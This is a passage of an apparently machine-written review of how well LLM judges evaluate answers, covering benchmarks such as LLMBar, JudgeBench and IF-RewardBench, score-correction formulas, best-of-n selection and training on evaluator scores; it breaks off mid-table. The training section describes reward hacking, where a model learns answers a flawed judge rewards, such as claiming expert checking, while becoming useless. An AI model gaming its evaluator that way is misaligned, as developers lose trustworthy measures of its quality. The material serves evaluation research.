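The same paper tested whether seven judges could detect scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. The claims were edited in different ways. For example, if the evidence supports saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin, one type of edit extends the claim to all basins. Another strengthens it by removing "may" or adding "substantially".

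A language model wrote the edits. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then decided whether one version claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept 246 edits that people agreed had overstated the claim and 96 that had left it unchanged. They set each judge's cutoff so that its invariance was at least 0.90.

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the harmless edits (invariance 0.945) and 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim (sensitivity 0.319). The table shows the average for each type of edit.

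| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
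| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Use more formal language | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the overstated claims, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the least consistent, so choosing a judge for consistency would have ruled it out. When it regraded an item, it gave exactly the same grade only 41% of the time, compared with 97% for Llama 4 Scout.

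These results concern overstated scientific claims, not instruction following, and the seven judges did not include any of the strongest models. The invariance figure also leaves out edits that made a sentence longer, which the researchers dropped because people disagreed about whether they changed the claim. But similar edits can matter in ordinary advice. For example, "A grinding noise may mean that the brake pads are worn" is sound, but removing "may" could lead a buyer to overlook a more serious fault.

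### Polished answers that break the instruction

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* introduced LLMBar in 2023, which tests more directly whether a judge notices broken instructions. It has 419 pairs of answers, 100 of them adapted from existing collections. The other 319 are designed to mislead the judge, and in these the answer that breaks the instruction is often more polished.

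For the largest group of traps, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar but different one. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. If a user asked for one short sentence on the most important safety check for a used car, the trap might be an elegant paragraph about negotiating the price. The researchers discarded most pairs of answers that ChatGPT-based judges got right, then checked the rest by hand.

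With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs, about as often as two experts agreed with each other, but in only 73.1% of the traps. Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as to prioritize whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction, raised accuracy on the traps to 80.8%. Having GPT-4 also write its own criteria and reference answer first raised it to 82.8%.

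In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found a related weakness by making several altered versions of the answers from a model that did well on Arena-Hard. In one version, they changed an important fact in every answer, for example from "always" to "never". In another, a language model rewrote the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone without changing the facts. They then had GPT-4o mini judge the versions and measured how much of the original score each one lost.

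| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Repetitive wording | 8% |

The judge's prompt listed correctness and style as separate criteria without ranking them, so it doesn't explain why tone counted for so much more. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because sarcasm affects every sentence while a wrong fact affects only one, and many users would also reject an obnoxious answer. But an error that turns "always" into "never" should be penalized by more than 13%. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges.

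Some judges have since done better on LLMBar than GPT-4, whose accuracy with the plain prompt works out at 76.5% when every pair counts equally. In a July 2026 study by Yang, Hou and Yang, GLM-5.1 reached 90.0%, close to the experts' 94%, but Qwen3-32B reached only 67.8%. Yang, Hou and Yang did not test the leading American models, which may do better than GLM-5.1. LLMBar is therefore becoming too easy to distinguish the best judges from one another, but it can still identify weak ones.

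### Wrong answers to hard questions

While LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which answer does what the user asked, JudgeBench tests whether it can tell which answer is correct. To build JudgeBench, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of 350 questions, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives the judge little help in telling them apart.

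Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o was right on 56.6% of pairs, and the best judge in the study, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, was right on 80.9%. A judge that guessed each verdict at random would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o beat chance by more than Tan and colleagues suggest when they call it only slightly better than random guessing.

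Judges were usually about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the questions themselves. GPT-4o was an exception in coding and mathematics. It solved 74% of the coding problems but recognised the correct program in only 60% of the pairs. In mathematics it solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to find than a full solution.

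Newer judges do much better. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 96%. The researchers may have scored contradictory verdicts more leniently, but this can't explain much of the improvement for Claude Opus 4.6, because that model rarely changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order.

Choosing between a right and a wrong answer is easier than judging one answer alone, because the judge can assume that one is wrong and look for the error where the two differ. JudgeBench also contains no advice or creative writing, so a score of 96% does not show that a judge will detect when an answer ignores half of what the user asked.

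### Checking each requirement

The most detailed evidence on broken instructions comes from *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026). It contains 842 instructions, each with a checklist of about five requirements on average. Of these, 393 are single requests, and 202 come from longer conversations in which earlier requirements still apply. The other 247 test whether a model follows a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything.

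Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 responses. All the responses to any one instruction came from the same model, which limits differences in style. Two people independently decided whether each response met each requirement, and a third checked samples and resolved disagreements. When an instruction came with code that could check the response, the researchers used the code instead of human annotators.

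The checklists also determine which of two responses is better. One response ranks above another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. For example, if the requirements are a single sentence, a safety check and a polite tone, a response that meets all three ranks above one that meets only the first two. If one response breaks only the single-sentence requirement and another breaks only the tone requirement, the researchers leave the pair out, because the checklist can't show which failure is worse.

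In the main test, the judge received the checklist and marked each requirement as met or broken. A response's score was the share of requirements the judge marked as met. The researchers compared the judge's ranking of the responses with the human ranking, using a version of Kendall's tau.

They also calculated separate F1 scores for met and broken requirements, since a judge can be good at recognising met requirements but bad at recognising broken ones. For broken requirements, precision is the share of the judge's complaints that are justified, and recall is the share of broken requirements that it finds. F1 combines the two as it does for ROUGE-L. The score for met requirements is calculated the same way.

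| Judge | F1, met requirements | F1, broken requirements | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

All the judges score well in the first column, but so would a judge that marked every requirement as met. Because the responses met 74.6% of the requirements, that judge would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.85. Llama 3.3 70B did no better. The judges differ more in the second column, where a judge that marked everything as met would score 0.

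Broken requirements also determine the ranking, because two ranked responses differ only in which requirements they break. Wen and colleagues therefore call detecting broken requirements the main bottleneck. Even people found this harder than recognising met requirements. The figures for people come from a new team that followed the same checking procedure, not from single raters.

Judges did best on requirements about numbers and format, which have fairly explicit standards. They did worst on style and on requirements that depend on the social situation, where the gap between judges and people was also largest. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit such requirements. For example, a reply to a complaint can be polite in most places and slightly cold in one.

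Judges also did worse when stronger models had written the responses, probably because those responses were better and more alike. A judge that easily tells weak models apart may therefore not help developers compare the latest ones. More requirements and longer conversations also made judging harder.

Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.284. A majority vote over five judgements raised GLM-4.6's correlation to 0.484, but raised Qwen3-32B's by only 0.011.

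### When the answer is partly right

A requirement can also be partly met. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 requirements as met, partly met or not met. The responses came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model chosen because it makes a natural mix of mistakes. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response has two grammatical sentences, but the second breaks the rule by ending with "a lone tree".

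Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy in this May 2026 study, at 85.8%. That is only slightly better than answering "met" every time. People marked 555 of the 653 requirements as met, so that strategy would be right 85.0% of the time. Eight of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting did worse than that.

Accuracy alone is an unfair measure of these judges, because it gives credit for always answering "met", which would never find a mistake. Lee, Koh and colleagues therefore also averaged the F1 scores for the three labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest average, 0.637, while always answering "met" would score only 0.31. The judges were weakest on the middle label, "partly met". When people had chosen that label, most judges were more likely to answer "met" than "partly met".

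The judges were much better at ignoring harmless changes. Rewording or reorganising a response in ways that left every label the same changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of their verdicts. The same pattern appeared with scientific claims, where judges usually ignored harmless changes but were much worse at noticing changes that mattered. It also fits Zhu's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted missing points far more often than it rejected points that were present.

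### What checklists and code can fix

A checklist keeps a judge from overlooking a requirement. Wen and colleagues also had judges compare responses without a checklist. In each cell of the table, the first number is the rank correlation when judges used the checklist, and the second is the rank correlation when they didn't.

| Judge | Single requests | Longer conversations | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
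| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.202 / 0.098 | 0.214 / 0.127 | 0.296 / −0.062 |

For single requests, the checklist made no difference to GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. It helped every judge when the requirements were spread over a conversation or a system prompt. This may be because a capable judge can probably find the requirements in one request by itself. The comparison is imperfect, because judges without a checklist compared responses in pairs, while those with one scored a single response at a time. Reward models, which can't use a checklist in this way, all had rank correlations below 0.2.

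Code can check requirements that have an exact test, such as the ban on the letter "e", instead of a judge. In *MCJudgeBench*, requirements about particular words, numbers and format account for about 24% of the type labels. The rest concern content, accuracy, style and faithfulness to a source, and usually need a judge.

Even when an instruction is split into separate requirements, each one can be hard to judge. In the first round of labelling for *IF-RewardBench*, people often disagreed about whether a response met a requirement (kappa of 0.67). The researchers resolved these disagreements by discussion, which a developer who runs a judge on thousands of answers can't do.

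How well a checklist works also depends on its items. An answer to the car question could stay under 200 words, mention safety and suggest an inspection, but still advise the buyer to have it done after paying. The judge would catch this only if an item required the inspection to come first. People corrected every checklist in *IF-RewardBench*, so lists that a model writes without supervision may work less well. On LLMBar's traps, having GPT-4 write its own criteria improved its accuracy only from 80.8% to 82.0%.

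Scoring by the share of requirements met also gives every item the same weight, so, like the averages Raschka warns about, it can hide a serious error. Developers can give some items more weight or make them compulsory, but they can't tell from the checklist which ones matter most.

### How much agreement proves

The studies of broken requirements used labels for one specific quality, while many other studies measure how often a judge agrees with a general preference, such as the votes in MT-Bench. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well simple programs could predict such preference labels from surface features alone.

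One program used only the length of the answers. Another used features such as punctuation, digits and capital letters, and a third used short strings of characters. None was given the user's request. The researchers trained the programs on some of the labels and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of pairs in which the best program picked the preferred answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

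| Label set | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, people's votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

This 55% to 67% range covers only these four public label sets, although the paper's abstract says it covers five. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of pairs, and the programs predicted those ratings poorly.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove such clues. Its designers tried to make sure judges couldn't do well by choosing the longer answer, but choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. This rate was closest to 50% on RM-Bench, probably because RM-Bench includes every pair in three different styles.

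Agreeing with 67% of MT-Bench's votes is therefore no evidence that a judge understood the answers. Current judges do clearly better, agreeing with about 85% when ties are left out. But in the original study, people agreed with each other on only 81% of pairs without ties, about 14 points above the best program. This narrow gap limits how well the test can show that a judge responds to quality rather than form.

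This result doesn't show that people vote for length or punctuation. MT-Bench includes models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and a stronger model may write longer, better-organised answers that are also more accurate. A program could then predict the votes from form even if people had voted entirely on content. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations. Short strings of characters also carry some meaning, so the third program had some information about content. The result also doesn't show that judges with 85% agreement rely on surface features, only that this level of agreement can't rule it out.

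Other label sets have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast current judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with baselines that never read the answer. On HelpSteer2, the judges matched people's ratings exactly 39% to 55% of the time, while a baseline that gave fixed ratings matched them 60% of the time. On answers to questions from a Reddit forum, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the ratings, and no judge did significantly better.

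The fixed ratings would be useless for ranking answers, but they score well on exact match because people's ratings cluster at a few levels. Exact match is therefore a poor measure here, even though it is easy to understand.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the cases where JEV was most confident and wrong according to people. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may come from rating conventions that the human raters followed and the judges never saw. Either way, a second judge's agreement adds much less evidence than an independent opinion would.

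Small edits avoid much of this difficulty. If a copy of an answer changes only "before" to "after", the two have almost the same length, format and style, so a judge that consistently prefers the right one must be responding to the word's meaning.

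## Can an imperfect evaluator still rank or train models well?

An evaluator that often misjudges single answers can still rank models correctly, because a ranking averages over hundreds of answers and many of the mistakes cancel out. Mistakes that favour one model remain, though, and testing on more answers only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Training is riskier than ranking, because a model can learn to write the kind of answer the evaluator wrongly rewards.

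### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose model A succeeds on 70% of items and model B on 60%. An LLM judge passes 92% of good answers (its true pass rate) and 30% of bad ones (its false pass rate). The two models then score:

$$\text{A: } 0.70 \times 0.92 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 73.4\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.60 \times 0.92 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 67.2\%$$

Both scores are too high, but A still comes first. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.2 because a good answer is only 62 percentage points more likely to pass than a bad one.

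Now suppose B's bad answers are more polished, so that the judge passes half of them. B's score rises to 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 75.2%, and B overtakes A. The judge still grades 85% of A's answers and 75% of B's correctly.

The table gives the chance that A, the better model, comes first in a test of a given size, assuming the judge's verdicts are independent.

| Answers per model | Same false pass rate for both models | Half of B's bad answers pass |
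|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found something similar with a real judge. The task was to find the top items in a ranking using 120 comparisons by a Llama model. The basic method found 50% of them, and choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised this only to 51%. Correcting the judge's bias raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%, because the better-chosen comparisons were no longer refining the wrong ranking.

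A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is right about a share $r$ of a model's answers, the model's score can be up to $1 - r$ too high or too low. With 85% agreement, a judge could in the worst case reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart. Real distortions are usually smaller, because the worst case requires every mistake to favour the weaker model. But leading models often differ by only a few points, so a smaller distortion could still reverse their order.

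A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own can completely reverse the ranking of models. Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model C gets those 70 and 10 others right, while model D gets those 70 and 20 others right. The judge marks the additional correct answers as wrong and the mistakes it shares as right, so C scores 90 and D scores 80. Dorner and colleagues found a less extreme effect when they used Llama 3 70B's answers to multiple-choice exam questions in place of the answer key. Llama was right 79% of the time, but the order of the ten best models changed considerably.

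According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), equal error rates across models are enough to preserve their ranking only when the judge has two possible verdicts. With three or more, the ranking can change. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3 and gives every mediocre answer a 3 instead of a 2, but scores all other answers correctly. A model whose answers are all mediocre would average 3.0 instead of 2.0. It would rank above a model with 60% excellent answers and 40% terrible ones, which would average 2.2, its true average.

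### Correcting the score

A researcher who knows the judge's two pass rates can work backwards from the observed score. If $t$ is the true success rate, $o$ the observed rate, $g$ the true pass rate and $f$ the false pass rate, then:

$$o = tg + (1 - t)f = f + t(g - f)$$

Solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false pass rate}}{\text{true pass rate} - \text{false pass rate}}$$

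For model A, this is (73.4 − 30) / (92 − 30) = 70%, which is correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

How much the correction matters depends on the judge. Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 99.9% of the points that were present in short answers and 10.4% of those that were missing. With those rates, A and B would score about 73% and 64%, so the gap would shrink by only one percentage point.

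The formula becomes unreliable when the judge passes good and bad answers at nearly the same rate. If it passed 55% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the denominator would be 0.05, and a one-point error in the observed rate would change the estimate by 20 points. If the two pass rates were equal, the denominator would be zero and the score would contain no information about quality.

The correction also fails when the pass rates differ between models but the researcher assumes they are the same. If half of B's bad answers pass, the original rates give B a corrected score of (75.2 − 30) / (92 − 30) = 72.9%, which widens its false lead over A from 1.8 points to 2.9. With B's own false pass rate of 50%, the formula gives the correct score of 60%.

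Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Mistral Large judged exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen appeared better. The shared correction uses one pair of pass rates for both models. The separate correction, explained below, uses human-labelled answers from each model.

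| Subject | True lead | Judge's verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction gave a wrong result that looked certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −49 to −19. The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. The judge's true pass rate was only about 9 points above its false pass rate for Gemma, compared with 38 points for Qwen. Even the separate corrections gave Gemma too large a lead.

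Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the difference between the two pass rates separately for each model before relying on any correction. This removes some of the savings, because answers from every model have to be labelled. Passing this check also doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. In mathematics, the difference was similar enough for the two models to pass, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal.

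### What a small human sample can do

A second method skips the pass rates and measures the judge's average error directly. People label a small sample of a model's answers, and the judge scores both the sample and a much larger set:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on the large set} + (\text{human rate on the sample} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a judge's scores. Suppose the judge passes 73.4% of 10,000 answers by model A. People label 200 others and find 140 good ones (70%), while the judge passes 148 of the same 200 (74%). The judge's pass rate on the sample is four points too high, so subtracting four points gives an estimate of 69.4% for A. An improved version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they track the human labels poorly, so in the worst case it relies on the human labels alone.

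The two methods suit different situations. The judge in the example overrates A by 3.4 points but B by 7.2, because B gives more bad answers. Using B's average error to correct A's score would give 66.2% instead of 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the formula with pass rates avoids this problem because it works even if the labelled set has a different share of good answers. One set of labels can then be used for many models, provided the judge's pass rates are the same for all of them.

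The table shows what 200 labels are worth for model A with each method, assuming the judge gives unlimited free verdicts. For the pass rates, half of the labelled answers are good and half are bad.

| Use of the 200 labels | 95% confidence interval for A |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 70% ± 6.4 points |
| To estimate the judge's pass rates | 70% ± 7.4 points |
| To estimate the judge's average error, with the best weighting | 70% ± 4.9 points |

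In the second row, using the judge's verdicts makes the estimate worse, because the uncertainty about the judge's pass rates outweighs the benefit of the extra answers. Using labels this way helps only if the judge is very accurate or the same labels are reused for several models.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed rate in that example equals the false pass rate, so the estimated true rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. Model A would need about 440 labels for an interval of that width.

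They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from the original MT-Bench study, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. It reduced the error in every model's estimated win rate, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to separate models of similar quality. None of the seven judges in the study was accurate enough on this data for the correction to give a narrower interval than the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

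### A limit on how much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on any method that combines human labels with a judge's verdicts to get an unbiased estimate. The judge can make each label worth at most this many labels:

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For model A, $\rho$ is about 0.64, so each label used with the judge is worth at most 1.7 labels used alone. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without the judge would still need 587 with it, however many verdicts it supplied.

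The main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 when a model is at least as good at answering as the judge is at judging, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers, so its verdicts are little help in identifying them. This is common when developers test a new model that may be better than any available judge.

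In practice the savings were usually smaller. When GPT-4 judged the six MT-Bench models, each label was worth at most two, and sometimes nearly two. On multiple-choice exam questions, labels were worth more than two only when leading models judged LLaMA 2 7B, a much weaker model. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof also applies to newer ones.

The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. Giving the judge a correct reference answer can make judging that much easier for questions with one right answer, though less often for advice or stories. For older automatic metrics, Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which this type of correction improved efficiency by only about 10%.

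Human labels of older models' answers could also help evaluate new models. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a method that uses past Chatbot Arena votes to learn how judges' verdicts differ from people's, then corrects the verdicts on a new model without new votes. This can work only if judges misjudge the new model's answers in much the same way as they did the older models' answers.

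### Judge rankings and human votes

Judge-based leaderboards can match human votes closely. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena in 2024. Such correlations usually cover models of very different quality, which are easy to rank.

The order of the leading models is less certain. Dorner and colleagues note that LLM judges did not always preserve the human ranking of the best models on MT-Bench. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that a judge's raw verdicts could also distort a ranking based on Chatbot Arena votes, and that their correction brought it closer to the human ranking. The choice of judge also matters, as the title of the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) indicates.

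LLM judges' rankings can match human rankings much less closely for creative work. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how LLM judges and human panels ranked models on marketing ideas. The Spearman correlation was typically 0.35 or less, and different judges often ranked the models differently. The study concludes that LLM judges should not replace expert review for this kind of work.

Reference-based metrics also become more accurate when researchers average over many answers. Thakur and colleagues' simple check for the reference answer ranked models much as people did, and Imajo and colleagues' character-counting benchmark scored models much as GPT-4o did. But both tests used questions with short, factual answers, so neither shows that BLEU or ROUGE can rank models well on open-ended instructions.

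The errors of BLEU and ROUGE often depend on how a model writes, so they are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose the reference is always a six-word sentence. One model repeats it and adds six words of harmless politeness, so its ROUGE-L average is 0.67. Another changes the most important word in every answer, as in "Check the radio before you buy", and averages 0.83. The second model would rank higher despite its useless answers, however many questions the test had.

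A judge can have the same kind of error if it favors one model's style, so averaging over more answers doesn't automatically give either method an advantage. With a metric, a developer can at least try new references by different writers and see whether the ranking changes.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers also use judges to choose one of several answers to the same request, a method called best-of-n selection. A judge that ranks whole models well may be bad at this, because the answers are often similar in quality.

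Suppose the answers to an easy request are all good and the answers to a hard one are all poor. If a judge scores every answer to the easy request 80 out of 100 and every answer to the hard one 40, its scores will correlate highly with human ratings, but they can't help choose between two answers to the same request.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each request on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request.

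Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice. For example, if random choices averaged 0.70 in quality and the best answers averaged 0.80, GPT-5's choices would average about 0.72. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Landesberg took the reference scores as given, so the exact figures depend on their quality.

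Many of the failures came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. The gain was also less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers.

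More candidates give a judge more chances to choose wrongly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents and found them less accurate at picking a verified result from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge, but the drop still means that accuracy on pairs overstates how well best-of-n selection will work.

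A developer who wants to use a judge in this way should therefore test it on several answers to the same instruction. Wen and colleagues designed *IF-RewardBench* to do this and found that judges' results on it predicted their success at best-of-n selection better than results on earlier benchmarks did.

### Training on an evaluator's scores

In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same instruction and an evaluator scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. As in best-of-n selection, the evaluator has to tell apart answers to the same instruction. If a judge gives them all the same score, the model can't learn anything from them.

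Training also changes which errors matter. Suppose a judge passes any answer that claims an expert has checked it, and one answer in 1,000 does so. This can raise a model's average score by at most 0.1 points, which hardly affects a leaderboard. During training, however, those answers earn high scores, so the model writes more of them, and the error can end up affecting many answers. LLM judges have given high scores to answers without any useful content, so a model could in principle learn to score well while becoming useless.

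Chang and colleagues used BLEU to train three small models, although a formula is open to the same problem and BLEU looks like an especially bad choice because a model could copy likely phrases. They started with 50,000 instructions, mostly for writing tasks, and selected the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they also trained the same models with scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with direct imitation of the references, and, for two of the three, with random scores.

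The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks, where higher is better. The last row is for the version that Qwen's developers trained themselves.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v1 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| Random scores | 65.0 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 53.2 | 35.3 |
| Imitating the references | 67.3 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
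| BLEU | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| Reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| Developers' own version | 78.8 | 37.9 | 17.1 | 70.9 | 51.2 |

BLEU did about as well as the reward model except on MT-Bench, where it was six points behind. Random scores barely helped, so the gain came from BLEU's scores rather than from the extra training alone. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU averaged 33.8 and the reward model 36.2. With Llama 3.1 8B, BLEU was slightly ahead (32.2 against 31.6), but imitating the references did better than either (33.2).

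Training on BLEU didn't seem to harm creative writing. On WildBench's creative tasks, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the version trained with the reward model. This is surprising, since each instruction had only one reference. One possible reason is that the model only has to learn what the higher-scoring answers in each group have in common, which may include staying on topic and using a suitable format, and doesn't have to reproduce the reference.

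An important weakness of these results is that an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored all four benchmarks. If training encouraged a habit that the judge scores highly, the scores would rise even if the responses were no better. The models trained with BLEU and with the reward model both used Markdown more often than the one trained to imitate the references, and several LLM judges are known to give higher scores to responses with Markdown.

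Chang and colleagues therefore also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers by the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Counting ties, one person rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second person preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%, so they chose the BLEU version more often only if fewer than 5% of the pairs were ties. Both people were co-authors, although they had not helped to set up the test, and they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.34 where both had a preference). The comparison supports the claim that the two versions are similar, but it is too small to rule out a modest difference.

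On an automatic test of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the model trained with the reward model on two of three question sets and about the same on the third. The test checks the claims in an answer but not whether the answer addresses the question.

Training also strengthened unintended habits. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The version trained with the reward model began 35.2% with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think training amplified a tendency the model already had, rather than BLEU rewarding the word itself. The habit is harmless, but it shows that a good benchmark score can hide a large change in behaviour. Training made only a single pass through 5,000 instructions, so longer training might expose more of BLEU's weaknesses.

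### Acting on a judge's feedback

An evaluator's mistakes can also do harm outside training, if a model revises its answers based on a judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 requirements that code can check. A judge listed the faults in each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and code checked the requirements again.

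In one version, the judge received only the response, not the user's instruction, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%. The model always had the instruction, so the loss came from following the judge's bad advice.

With the judge's comments, the model fixed about as many broken requirements as it did with the bare request (90 compared with 98), but it broke 331 requirements that it had previously met, compared with 56 with the bare request. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while making other changes. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

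A judge without access to the user's request is unrealistic, so Kumar and colleagues also tested one that was given the request without its requirements, as if a developer had put those in a separate system prompt. With this judge, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, while simply asking for a revision raised it by 5.9 points on the same responses.

They repeated the main experiment on factual questions and school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or answers correct. On the factual questions, the judge without the needed information was given the question but not the source text. The perfect report came from a program that identified exactly which requirements were unmet or which answers were wrong.

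| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
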